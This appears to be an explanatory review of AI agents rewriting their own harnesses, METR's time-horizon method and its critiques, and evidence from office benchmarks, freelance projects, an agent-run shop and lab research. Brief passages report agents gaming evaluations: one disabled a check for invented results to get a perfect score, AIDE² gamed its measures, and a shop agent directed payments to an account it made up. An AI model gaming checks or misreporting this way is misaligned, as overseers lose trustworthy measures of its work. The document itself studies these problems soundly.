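| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The improvement in paper review is smaller than the rise from 0 to 0.71 suggests, because the first agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format, and a coin toss would get half of these yes-or-no decisions right. Hyperagents' lead over the version adapted by hand could also be due to chance. The system's achievement is that it did at least as well without anyone adapting it.

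To test whether the meta agents had learned something general, the researchers moved them to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each meta agent could produce up to 50 new agents but could no longer change itself. The original meta agent did not improve the median score, while those from the paper review and robotics runs improved it by 0.63. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.62 and transferring only the task agent gave 0.10, so the useful part was the procedure for making improvements.

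Some of what transferred was simple record-keeping. The meta agents had built a performance tracker and a memory for their conclusions. For example, they noted that version 55 was the most accurate paper reviewer but too harsh, while version 64 was better balanced, and that a later version should combine the two. They also noted that version 66 was accepting 94 percent of papers because the changes in version 65 had overcorrected.

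The transferred agents showed a clearer gain in speed than in final score. After 200 rounds on mathematics grading, the full system scored 0.64 when it started from the transferred agents and 0.61 when it started from the original one, a difference that could be due to chance. When it started from a human-designed grader, it raised accuracy on the complete test from 56.1 to 60.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

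### Better evidence for each edit

Later systems were designed to get more from each round. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, chooses parents partly by how well their descendants perform. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept that method but gave the editor more information. Besides one failed attempt, the editor could see two attempts by the same agent at different tasks, or attempts by two agents at the same task. If only one of those two agents succeeded, the editor could look for what that agent had done differently.

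They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, and allowed each method 200 evaluations and 24 rewrites. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the score rose from 68.3 to 78.3 percent. The Huxley-Gödel method reached 73.3 percent, only three tasks fewer. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the score rose from 50.8 to 93.2 percent, compared with 77.9 percent for the Huxley-Gödel method. The SWE-bench run took 96 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors, and the Polyglot run took 40.

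The Polyglot harness also helped on tests it had not evolved on. It raised Qwen's score from 16.7 to 26.7 percent on a sample from the harder SWE-bench Pro and from 41.7 to 55.0 percent on a multilingual version. The SWE-bench harness raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on the 60 tasks from 45 to 75 percent. Liu and colleagues caution that they could do only a few independent runs, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

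In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) tried to predict which edits would work before running them. In each run, the system first tested 96 edits and fitted a simple formula that estimated an edit's value from its text and its parent's score. In each later round, the model proposed eight edits, and the system tested only the one with the highest estimate. The researchers repeated every experiment twelve times and scored the final agents on tasks not used in the search.

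| Model and test | Original harness | Huxley-Gödel method | Edits scored in advance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |

HumanEval+ consists of short programming problems. The gains of 4 to 8 points over the original harness are far smaller than the gains of 30 points or more in the best-known results. The harnesses and tests differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the repeated runs and unused tasks make the smaller gains more trustworthy. The advantage over the Huxley-Gödel method is small, and on HumanEval+ with GPT-4o it could be due to chance. Every method used 8,496 or 9,280 evaluations per run, and the method that scores edits in advance used about two thirds or more of them to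 test the first 96 edits.

### Does the editor get better?

A fixed editor with enough attempts can produce a better agent, so a better final agent doesn't prove that the agent has become better at improving itself. A direct test is to give an old editor and a new one the same starting agent and budget, then compare the agents they produce. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, only four made this comparison. Only 22 percent of the 90 studies evaluated two or more repeats of the whole process.

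The Hyperagents transfer experiment makes essentially this comparison, and the new meta agents clearly did better. But the starting agent scored zero because of its answer format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the harness of an agent that does machine-learning research. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. On four tests not used in the search, the final agent matched or beat one that engineers had developed over two years. It also gamed its measures less often, with the rate falling from 55 to 32 percent on a separate set of tasks that involved speeding up code for graphics processors. When the researchers started from a stronger agent, they found no clear winner.

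However, the engineers' agent made all the edits in that run. The researchers then let one of the improved agents do the editing, with three runs for each editor. Final grades averaged 0.780 when the improved agent did the editing and 0.782 when the engineers' agent did. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say that more runs would cost too much.

### What self-editing can reach

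On an optimistic reading, an agent that can program can improve any part of itself that exists as code, including its tools, memory, harness and, as Hyperagents demonstrated, much of its procedure for improvement. It could also improve the script that trains its model. Darwin Gödel Machine proposes this but leaves it to future work because of the computing it would require.

Bobadilla-Suarez (2026) argues in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that a frozen model need not put a fixed ceiling on an agent's performance. An agent that keeps revising its work gets diminishing returns while it can only choose from the same set of changes, but new tools or a new way of dividing up tasks might enlarge that set. The paper proposes an experiment to test this but doesn't run it. Its existing data suggest that agents built on similar models share a limit. On 23 of 55 tasks, most of the 30 agents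 from one model family failed, and on at least one task all 30 failed.

The experiments better fit the more sceptical reading, which is that these systems search for better harnesses around a frozen model, using a benchmark that people chose. The Darwin Gödel Machine still made most of its gains when its editor was held fixed, and many of its discoveries, such as more precise editing and repeated attempts, are ordinary harness engineering. New models have also brought improvements as large as those from self-editing. Qwen3.6 solved 68.3 percent of its SWE-bench sample before any self-editing, more than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent solved on a larger sample after two weeks of self-editing.

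But the search is still useful. The model reads records of failure, proposes a cause and writes a working repair, which random changes could not do. Some of the resulting harnesses also help other models on other tests. This supports the claim that a model can make its own tools. It gives weaker support to the idea of a brain that improves itself, because the model's weights don't change during the search.

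An agent can rewrite its own program without using scores on outside tasks to guide the changes. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), an agent tries several changes to itself in parallel, combines the ones that pass a check, and keeps the combination if it passes another. The process still depends on these checks, so if one misses something important, the agent can keep a harmful change and use it in every later round. A company would face this problem if it let its purchasing agent rewrite itself and tested only whether the business software accepted the orders.

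## Measurements of how long a task an agent can finish

A percentage score on a test such as SWE-bench depends on how hard the tasks are, so it gives little idea of whether an agent could handle an hour's work or a week's. Since March 2025, METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has instead reported agents' results as time horizons, which measure the tasks an agent can finish by how long they take people. Its chart of time horizons has become some of the most widely cited evidence about the pace of AI progress.

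### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to work as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

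Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that people typically make about four attempts at each task. METR had no valid measurements for 29 percent of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it relied on an expert's figure.

An agent then attempts each task six times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. People review any attempts that may have gamed the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

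log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β · log₂ *t*.

Here *p* is the agent's probability of success, *t* is the time people need in minutes, and log is the natural logarithm. The ratio *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of success, which are 4 to 1 when *p* is 0.8. The number α sets the odds on a one-minute task, and β is the amount by which the logarithm of the odds falls whenever the task doubles in length. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any chosen probability:

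*t* = 2^((α − log(*p*/(1 − *p*)))/β).

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at tasks of each of these lengths:

| Time people need | Agent's successes out of 100 |
|---:|---:|
| 4 minutes | 94 |
| 16 minutes | 80 |
| 64 minutes | 50 |
| 256 minutes | 20 |
| 1,024 minutes | 6 |

The odds are about 16 to 1 at 4 minutes, 4 to 1 at 16 minutes and even at 64 minutes. They halve each time the task doubles in length, so β is log 2, or about 0.69. At one minute the same pattern gives odds of 64 to 1, so α is log 64, or about 4.16. For a 50 percent chance, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is 2^(4.16/0.69), or 64 minutes. For an 80 percent chance, the odds are 4 and their logarithm is about 1.39, so the horizon is 2^((4.16 − 1.39)/0.69), or 16 minutes.

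On the same curve, this agent's 99 percent horizon is only 39 seconds. METR doesn't report horizons at that level because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

### What a horizon does and does not mean

An agent's two-hour horizon refers to how long a person would need for the task. The agent may take less time, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

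Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier fixes can understand.

The 50 percent success rate is an average over tasks that differ a lot in difficulty. METR's example is GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which group a job belonged to could predict the outcome much better than from the horizon alone.

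In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) warned that people can't necessarily delegate every task shorter than an agent's time horizon. The agent in the example fails one in five 16-minute tasks. METR also cautioned against treating the 80 percent horizon as a separate measurement, because both horizons come from a single curve with two adjustable numbers. If the agent improved only at the 256-minute tasks, the curve would flatten, and its 80 percent horizon could fall even though it hadn't become worse at any task.

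The people in the comparison also see each task for the first time, as a new hire or a freelancer would. An employee who already knows the project would often finish sooner, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long experts take.

A horizon describes a model together with its harness. METR tests harnesses on a small set of tasks before the main test, and may use ReAct, Claude Code or Codex. When it replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, the estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes on the same tasks, while the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Both changes were well within the margin of error, though o3 solved significantly more tasks with Vivaria.

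### The trend until early 2026

METR's original results showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR expanded its test from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares the estimates from the two versions. The table shows 50 percent horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

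| Model | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for models since 2024. The choice of starting year matters even more than the choice of tasks. A horizon that doubles every 196 days, the rate since 2019, grows less than fourfold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about seventeenfold.

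The enlarged set soon became too easy for the models too. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. But the confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails, and few remained.

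In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the task set as nearly saturated and said it needed longer tasks. In a March note, METR (2026) said that fixing a curve-fitting mistake had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent, with less effect on older ones. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

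The human times were also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26.

### The update of November 2026

METR published a new version of its time horizon plot on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities AI research depends on are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting, reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and that progress has remained exponential on tasks a program can check.

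The longer tasks make it possible to measure better models, but how long those tasks take people is still uncertain. Paying several engineers to spend weeks on the same problem is expensive, so the lengths of the new tasks are estimates. Any error in them directly changes the measured time horizon. If METR expects a job to take people 100 hours and it would take them 50, an agent that completes it gets credit for a task twice as long as the one it did.

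The update also includes open-ended tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Designing an evaluation means choosing an ability worth measuring, finding a task that requires it and anticipating how a system could pass without that ability. People make mistakes in this work too. Apple's researchers, for example, used river-crossing puzzles that were impossible to solve.

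METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, but newer models are better at the task. METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 and similar models "borderline above the bar", whereas the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than usefulness, since otherwise the two findings would conflict. For instance, a design could be coherent and workable but not useful because it measures something METR already measures well.

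The zero would be easier to interpret with a human score for comparison. Most of the ideas a competent researcher jots down for new tests probably go unused, so if METR's staff would also reject nine in ten designs from their own colleagues, an agent's failure to produce a useful one would be weaker evidence against it. The result still shows that METR could not yet hand this part of its work to a model.

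In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people in a direct comparison. This task has no equivalent of the validator that checks a plan or the hidden tests that check a program. An argument can be fluent and still assume what it sets out to prove, so the only way to establish its quality is to ask people who are good at judging arguments. These people may disagree with each other, which limits how precisely anyone can measure a model against them.

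METR had already used tests of this sort on Claude Mythos 5.1. Its September summary of that evaluation (METR, 2026) lists Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which tests conceptual reasoning. METR ran these alongside a more conventional machine-learning contest with a measurable result. These tasks matter to METR because it wants to know how close AI is to automating AI research, which involves deciding which experiments are worth running as well as writing the code for them.

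Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, Newsroom America reports. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on them.

### Does human time measure difficulty?

METR's formula assumes that every doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂ *t* in the formula with *f*(log₂ *t*), where *f* can bend to fit the results but must be the same for all models and never decrease.

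The fitted *f* is close to a straight line over most of its range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person half an hour were only slightly harder for the models than tasks that take a few minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

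To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their formulas to about four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest, repeating this so that each fifth was held out once. Their predictions were more accurate than those of an improved version of METR's formula on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the correction changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the growth is exponential.

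They do see a problem for longer tasks, because METR's data stop at about 30 hours and difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If *f* is flat between two days and two weeks, a modest improvement could take a model from two-day tasks to two-week tasks. If it is steep there, time horizons could stop growing even while models keep getting better.

Their analysis also found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases. If the attempts were independent and the formula described each task's odds correctly, the figure would be about 60 percent. The higher observed figure fits the pattern METR saw with GPT-5, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents fail at long tasks mainly because random slips accumulate. Random slips would make some attempts at a task fail and let others succeed, but more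 often the agent either can do a particular task or can't.

### How robust are the numbers?

A second reanalysis, by a LessWrong contributor who writes as ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined the human times themselves. METR treats each task's time as exactly known, even when it comes from a few attempts or an estimate. ErnestScribbler added that uncertainty to the calculation and tried several alternatives. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent, but the horizons proved less stable:

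| Change to the analysis | Effect on the horizons |
|---|---|
| Include uncertainty in the human times | Confidence intervals widen by 14% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the differences between people | Horizons shift by a factor of 2.3, up or down |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28–47% |

The last change raises horizons because METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. Someone who gave up after five hours might have needed ten, and leaving such people out makes the task look shorter than it is. The factor of 2.3 is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use a particular figure. Dividing and multiplying METR's estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 by 2.3 gives a range from a little over 2 hours to about 12.

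A systematic error of this kind multiplies every horizon by the same number, so it does not change the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would change it. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger engineers may have worked on the harder tasks, which would cause such an error, but only METR has the data to test this. Those engineers' times would be too short for a typical professional, and correcting them would lengthen the estimates for the harder tasks and make progress look faster.

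A stable doubling time in the past doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue. METR prefers an exponential trend because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and because growth showed no sign of slowing. But Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable trends to the data from the enlarged set and found that they fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Moss also argues that METR's 80 percent horizons are about ten times too long, which would affect anyone who uses them to decide what to delegate.

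Other critics think METR's method understates progress. People also fail at long tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with human success rates instead of a fixed 50 percent. Its horizon is the length of the longest task at which a model is more reliable than the people METR tested. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The idea is sensible, but the result depends even more than METR's on the human attempts, which are the weakest part of the data.

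### From software to other work

Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have clear instructions, require no knowledge of a particular workplace and have results that a program can score. A long horizon on such tasks is good evidence that one model with fixed weights can guide an agent successfully through many dependent steps. This ability is broad, because code can be used for so many other things, but it is still much narrower than competence in every domain.

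METR has applied its method to other fields and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Quoting a single horizon for a model is therefore misleading, because the same model might finish day-long tasks in one field but only minute-long tasks in another. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which calculates horizons for mathematical programming puzzles, also treats them as summaries of one benchmark that depend on its tasks and human baseline.

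In some fields, the time a person needs for a task is a poor guide to whether a model will succeed at it, so a time horizon has little meaning. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that this was true of understanding videos, and another group's similar result for a broad range of economic tasks. A person may need an hour to watch a film and a second to recognise a face in it, but those times are little help in judging which task is harder for a machine.

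Even within software, results depend on how the work is scored. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when assessors judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to maintainers. This helps explain the gap described by Naam (2026) in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, who calculates that, at 80 percent success, horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work. In January, Nathan Witkin had argued in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks were unrealistic and its human timings weak.

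### Why judgement lags behind

The poor results on judgement tasks could mean that models lack an ability, that developers have had no good way to train it, or that testers can't measure it properly.

Some evidence supports the training explanation. Developers can't reward a choice of research direction as quickly as code that passes its tests, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. The research institute Epoch AI found in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no speed-up on a machine-learning test that models took without outside tools, which recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it could have missed a change.

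A missing training signal would explain why models lack an ability, so the two explanations are compatible. The models that scored arguments were worse at it than people, whatever the cause. But if the cause is a missing training signal, there is reason to expect improvement if developers find a substitute for automatic checks, such as grades from experts. The move from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year also counts against a fixed limit, although two verbal ratings are weak evidence of how fast models are improving.

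Measurement difficulty can't easily explain the whole gap. Noisy grading would blur the difference between models and people, but it wouldn't consistently favour people. The difficulty does make the size of the gap uncertain, and it is why judgement has no equivalent of the time-horizon chart. Part of the apparent gap may also exist because automatic scoring overstates models' performance on the tasks where they look strongest.

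A model trained on expert grades might learn what those experts like without getting better at judging. Similarly, one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents got a perfect score by disabling the check for invented results. To tell the difference, testers would need judgement tasks that the developers had not trained for, and other experts to mark them.

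## Evidence from workplaces and paid work

Real jobs include both tasks that a program can check and tasks that need judgement. Someone who handles a company's orders fills in forms, which software can verify, but also has to decide whether to believe a supplier's excuse. The evidence on how agents handle such work comes from benchmarks that imitate office work and from agents that did freelance projects, ran a shop or helped to build the next AI models.

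### Benchmarks of office work

OSWorld 2.0 tests how well an agent operates a computer. A group led from the University of Hong Kong released the original OSWorld in 2024. In that version, an agent sees the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard to do tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting, and a script checks the result. People completed about 72 percent of the tasks, and the best model at the time completed about 12 percent.

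*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement from September 2026, gives scores for the new version, Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench. OpenAI lists the first two under computer use and AutomationBench under professional work. It intends Astra for jobs such as filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising a calendar, and installing and testing software.

| Model | OSWorld 2.0 | AutomationBench | Agents' Last Exam |
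|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 41.4% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | 18.1% | 53.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 31.4% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 17.4% | 48.7% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since September, so the best agents today would probably score higher.

The OSWorld figure includes partial credit, so it can be misread as the share of tasks completed. An agent that did four fifths of every task and finished none could score 80 percent, and so could one that finished 80 of 100 tasks and made no progress on the rest. The second agent would be far more useful in an office. The score also covers only tasks that work without internet access, which leaves out much of what people do at a desk.

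Companies don't all score the test the same way, either. Anthropic used modified tasks and grading in its report on Claude Fable 5.1, while OpenAI's table uses the official settings for Claude. OpenAI also reports each model's best result at any level of reasoning effort, and customers may be paying for a different level.

Astra scored 6.9 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0 and 23.3 points higher on AutomationBench, where it more than doubled Sol's score. Progress on one kind of office task therefore doesn't reliably predict progress on another. Astra was also faster in OpenAI's simulations, taking roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld task, compared with 75 for Sol.

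### Freelance projects

An AI agent can pass a benchmark task without being able to produce work a customer would pay for. Scale AI, which supplies training data, and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tested that ability more directly in October 2025 with the Remote Labor Index. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, including architectural drawings, animated videos, 3D models, games and data dashboards. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large projects raised the averages to about 29 hours and $630.

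An agent received the client's brief and the same files as the freelancer. People then compared its work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. They gave no partial credit, so a floor plan with one room missing counted as a failure, as it probably would for the client.

The best agent in the first round, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects, or 6 out of 240. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 2.1 percent and GPT-5 on 1.7 percent. The most common complaint was poor quality, followed by incomplete work, such as a video much shorter than the brief required. Some files were corrupt or empty. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and simple interactive charts.

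Those results are out of date, since the models are more than a year old and later ones are much better at using a computer. But they show that two measurements of the same generation could differ widely. GPT-5 had a time horizon of two to four hours on METR's software tasks, depending on the task set, yet it failed almost every freelance project. This is partly because most of the projects were longer than that. Another likely reason is that an agent can check a program by running it, but it can't easily tell that an animation looks clumsy.

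### An agent in charge of a shop

Unlike a freelance project, which ends when the client gets the files, running a business involves returning customers, stock that runs out and money the owner can lose. In Project Vend, which began in early 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put a Claude agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers and answered customers on the office chat system, while people restocked the shelves.

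The first agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was good at finding suppliers for unusual products but lost money over about a month. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only said it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a while told people to pay into an account it had invented.

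In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The shop had expanded to New York and London and now rarely had a week with a loss. Anthropic had given the agent a customer database and better stock records, which showed what each item had cost. It had also made the agent follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting a figure to a customer, and considered these among the most useful changes. A second agent, appointed as chief executive to impose discipline, helped much less because it approved most requests for refunds and other lenient treatment.

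The shop agent still made odd legal mistakes. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. It also offered someone a security job at less than California's minimum wage.

The model, the tools and the rules all changed between the two phases, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the model. Many of the customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed trying to trick the agent, so an ordinary shop might have been easier to run. On the other hand, the losses mattered little to the owner. The trial is best taken as showing that one LLM can handle most of the decisions in a small business, and that checklists helped to compensate for its weak commercial judgement.

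### OpenAI's record of delegated research

The largest body of evidence from actual work comes from the AI companies themselves, which use their agents to develop new models. In November, OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), with estimates of how often its coding agents complete research tasks without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

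| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Results also varied with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79 percent of tasks that involved watching a training run for problems and 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. Serving code might be easier to check, because engineers can test it and measure its speed, so ease of checking alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Possible explanations are that serving code has to fit into a large, unfamiliar system and that the two kinds of task differ in length.

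OpenAI had described an earlier version of its method in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). The company grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would take and used an AI agent to classify the outcomes. The success rates covered only tasks whose outcomes OpenAI could determine.

Leaving out uncertain tasks can change the success rate a lot. Suppose 40 tasks out of 100 clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain. The reported success rate would be 40 out of 60, or 67 percent, but the true rate could be anything from 40 to 80 percent. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, so they don't continue the September series.

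A bigger difficulty is that researchers choose what to delegate, so the success rate can rise even if agents don't improve. If agents always succeeded at 79 percent of monitoring tasks and 25 percent of serving tasks, and researchers delegated equal numbers of each, the overall rate would be 52 percent. If researchers learned from experience and made three quarters of the tasks monitoring, it would rise to about 66 percent. People who trust an agent more may also give it harder jobs, which would hide real progress. OpenAI cautions that the change in its figures doesn't isolate a change in ability.

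The absolute level is perhaps more surprising than the trend. If success falls steadily as tasks get longer, the two October figures imply a 50% chance of success on tasks of a little over two hours, while METR's estimates for the best models had passed 16 hours by May. Besides the 33-fold gap between projected horizons and OpenAI's own, Naam calculates a 41-fold gap for Google, and says OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did.

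Some of that gap may come from how people estimate task length. METR times people who are new to a project, so a task it counts as eight hours might take three for an OpenAI researcher who knows the project. A colleague's request may also leave out much of what the agent needs to know, while METR's instructions include it. It isn't clear that these differences explain a factor of 33, so a high benchmark horizon probably overstates what an agent can finish alone in a real research group.

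OpenAI's researchers still find the agents useful. By October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, according to EconoTimes. These figures measure usage, so they would also rise if agents became more wasteful or researchers switched to a more expensive model. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports a survey that gave 101 people a hypothetical choice, in which the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of the team's staff to keep frontier agents for three months.

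In interviews, researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights about pre-training for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. OpenAI's September figures show the same division of labour between people and agents, since high-level planning made up only a minimal part of the text its agents produced.

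### What it means for Claude to lead a task

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's research and development AI carries out. The index is based on Epoch AI's scale of automation, which runs from no AI involvement, through assistance, collaboration and AI-led tasks, to tasks the AI does entirely alone. An AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt while people supervise. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found and fixed a fault in a data pipeline, tested the fix, then asked an engineer whether to put it into use.

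IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic made the estimate:

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, chat messages and other documents for July 2026.
2. It arranged them in a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out the work in these categories and how much AI contributed.
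4. A separate copy of Claude, acting as a judge, assigned each a level on the scale.

The Rundown AI adds that the index weights tasks by the working time people spend on them, so a rare but time-consuming task can count for more than a frequent quick one. By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous.

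Anthropic's 26 percent can't be compared with OpenAI's 46 percent. OpenAI's figure is a success rate on tasks that researchers handed over, while Anthropic's is a share of all the measured work, including work that nobody would hand over. A task can also count as led by Claude even if the result needed correction, because the scale measures who did most of the work, not how good it was.

The rise is steep partly because the two levels are divided by a sharp line at half of the task. If Claude did slightly less than half of many tasks in February and slightly more than half in August, a modest improvement would move all of them to the higher level. Another weakness is that Claude rates Claude's contribution, and both copies could share a tendency to overrate it. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor these measures.

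METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the development of Anthropic's models. The Rundown AI reports that METR found benchmark results on clearly defined tasks improving 1.9 times as fast as in the past, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to a summary by Globaia, METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up and ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation. AI helped mainly by assisting researchers, because it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

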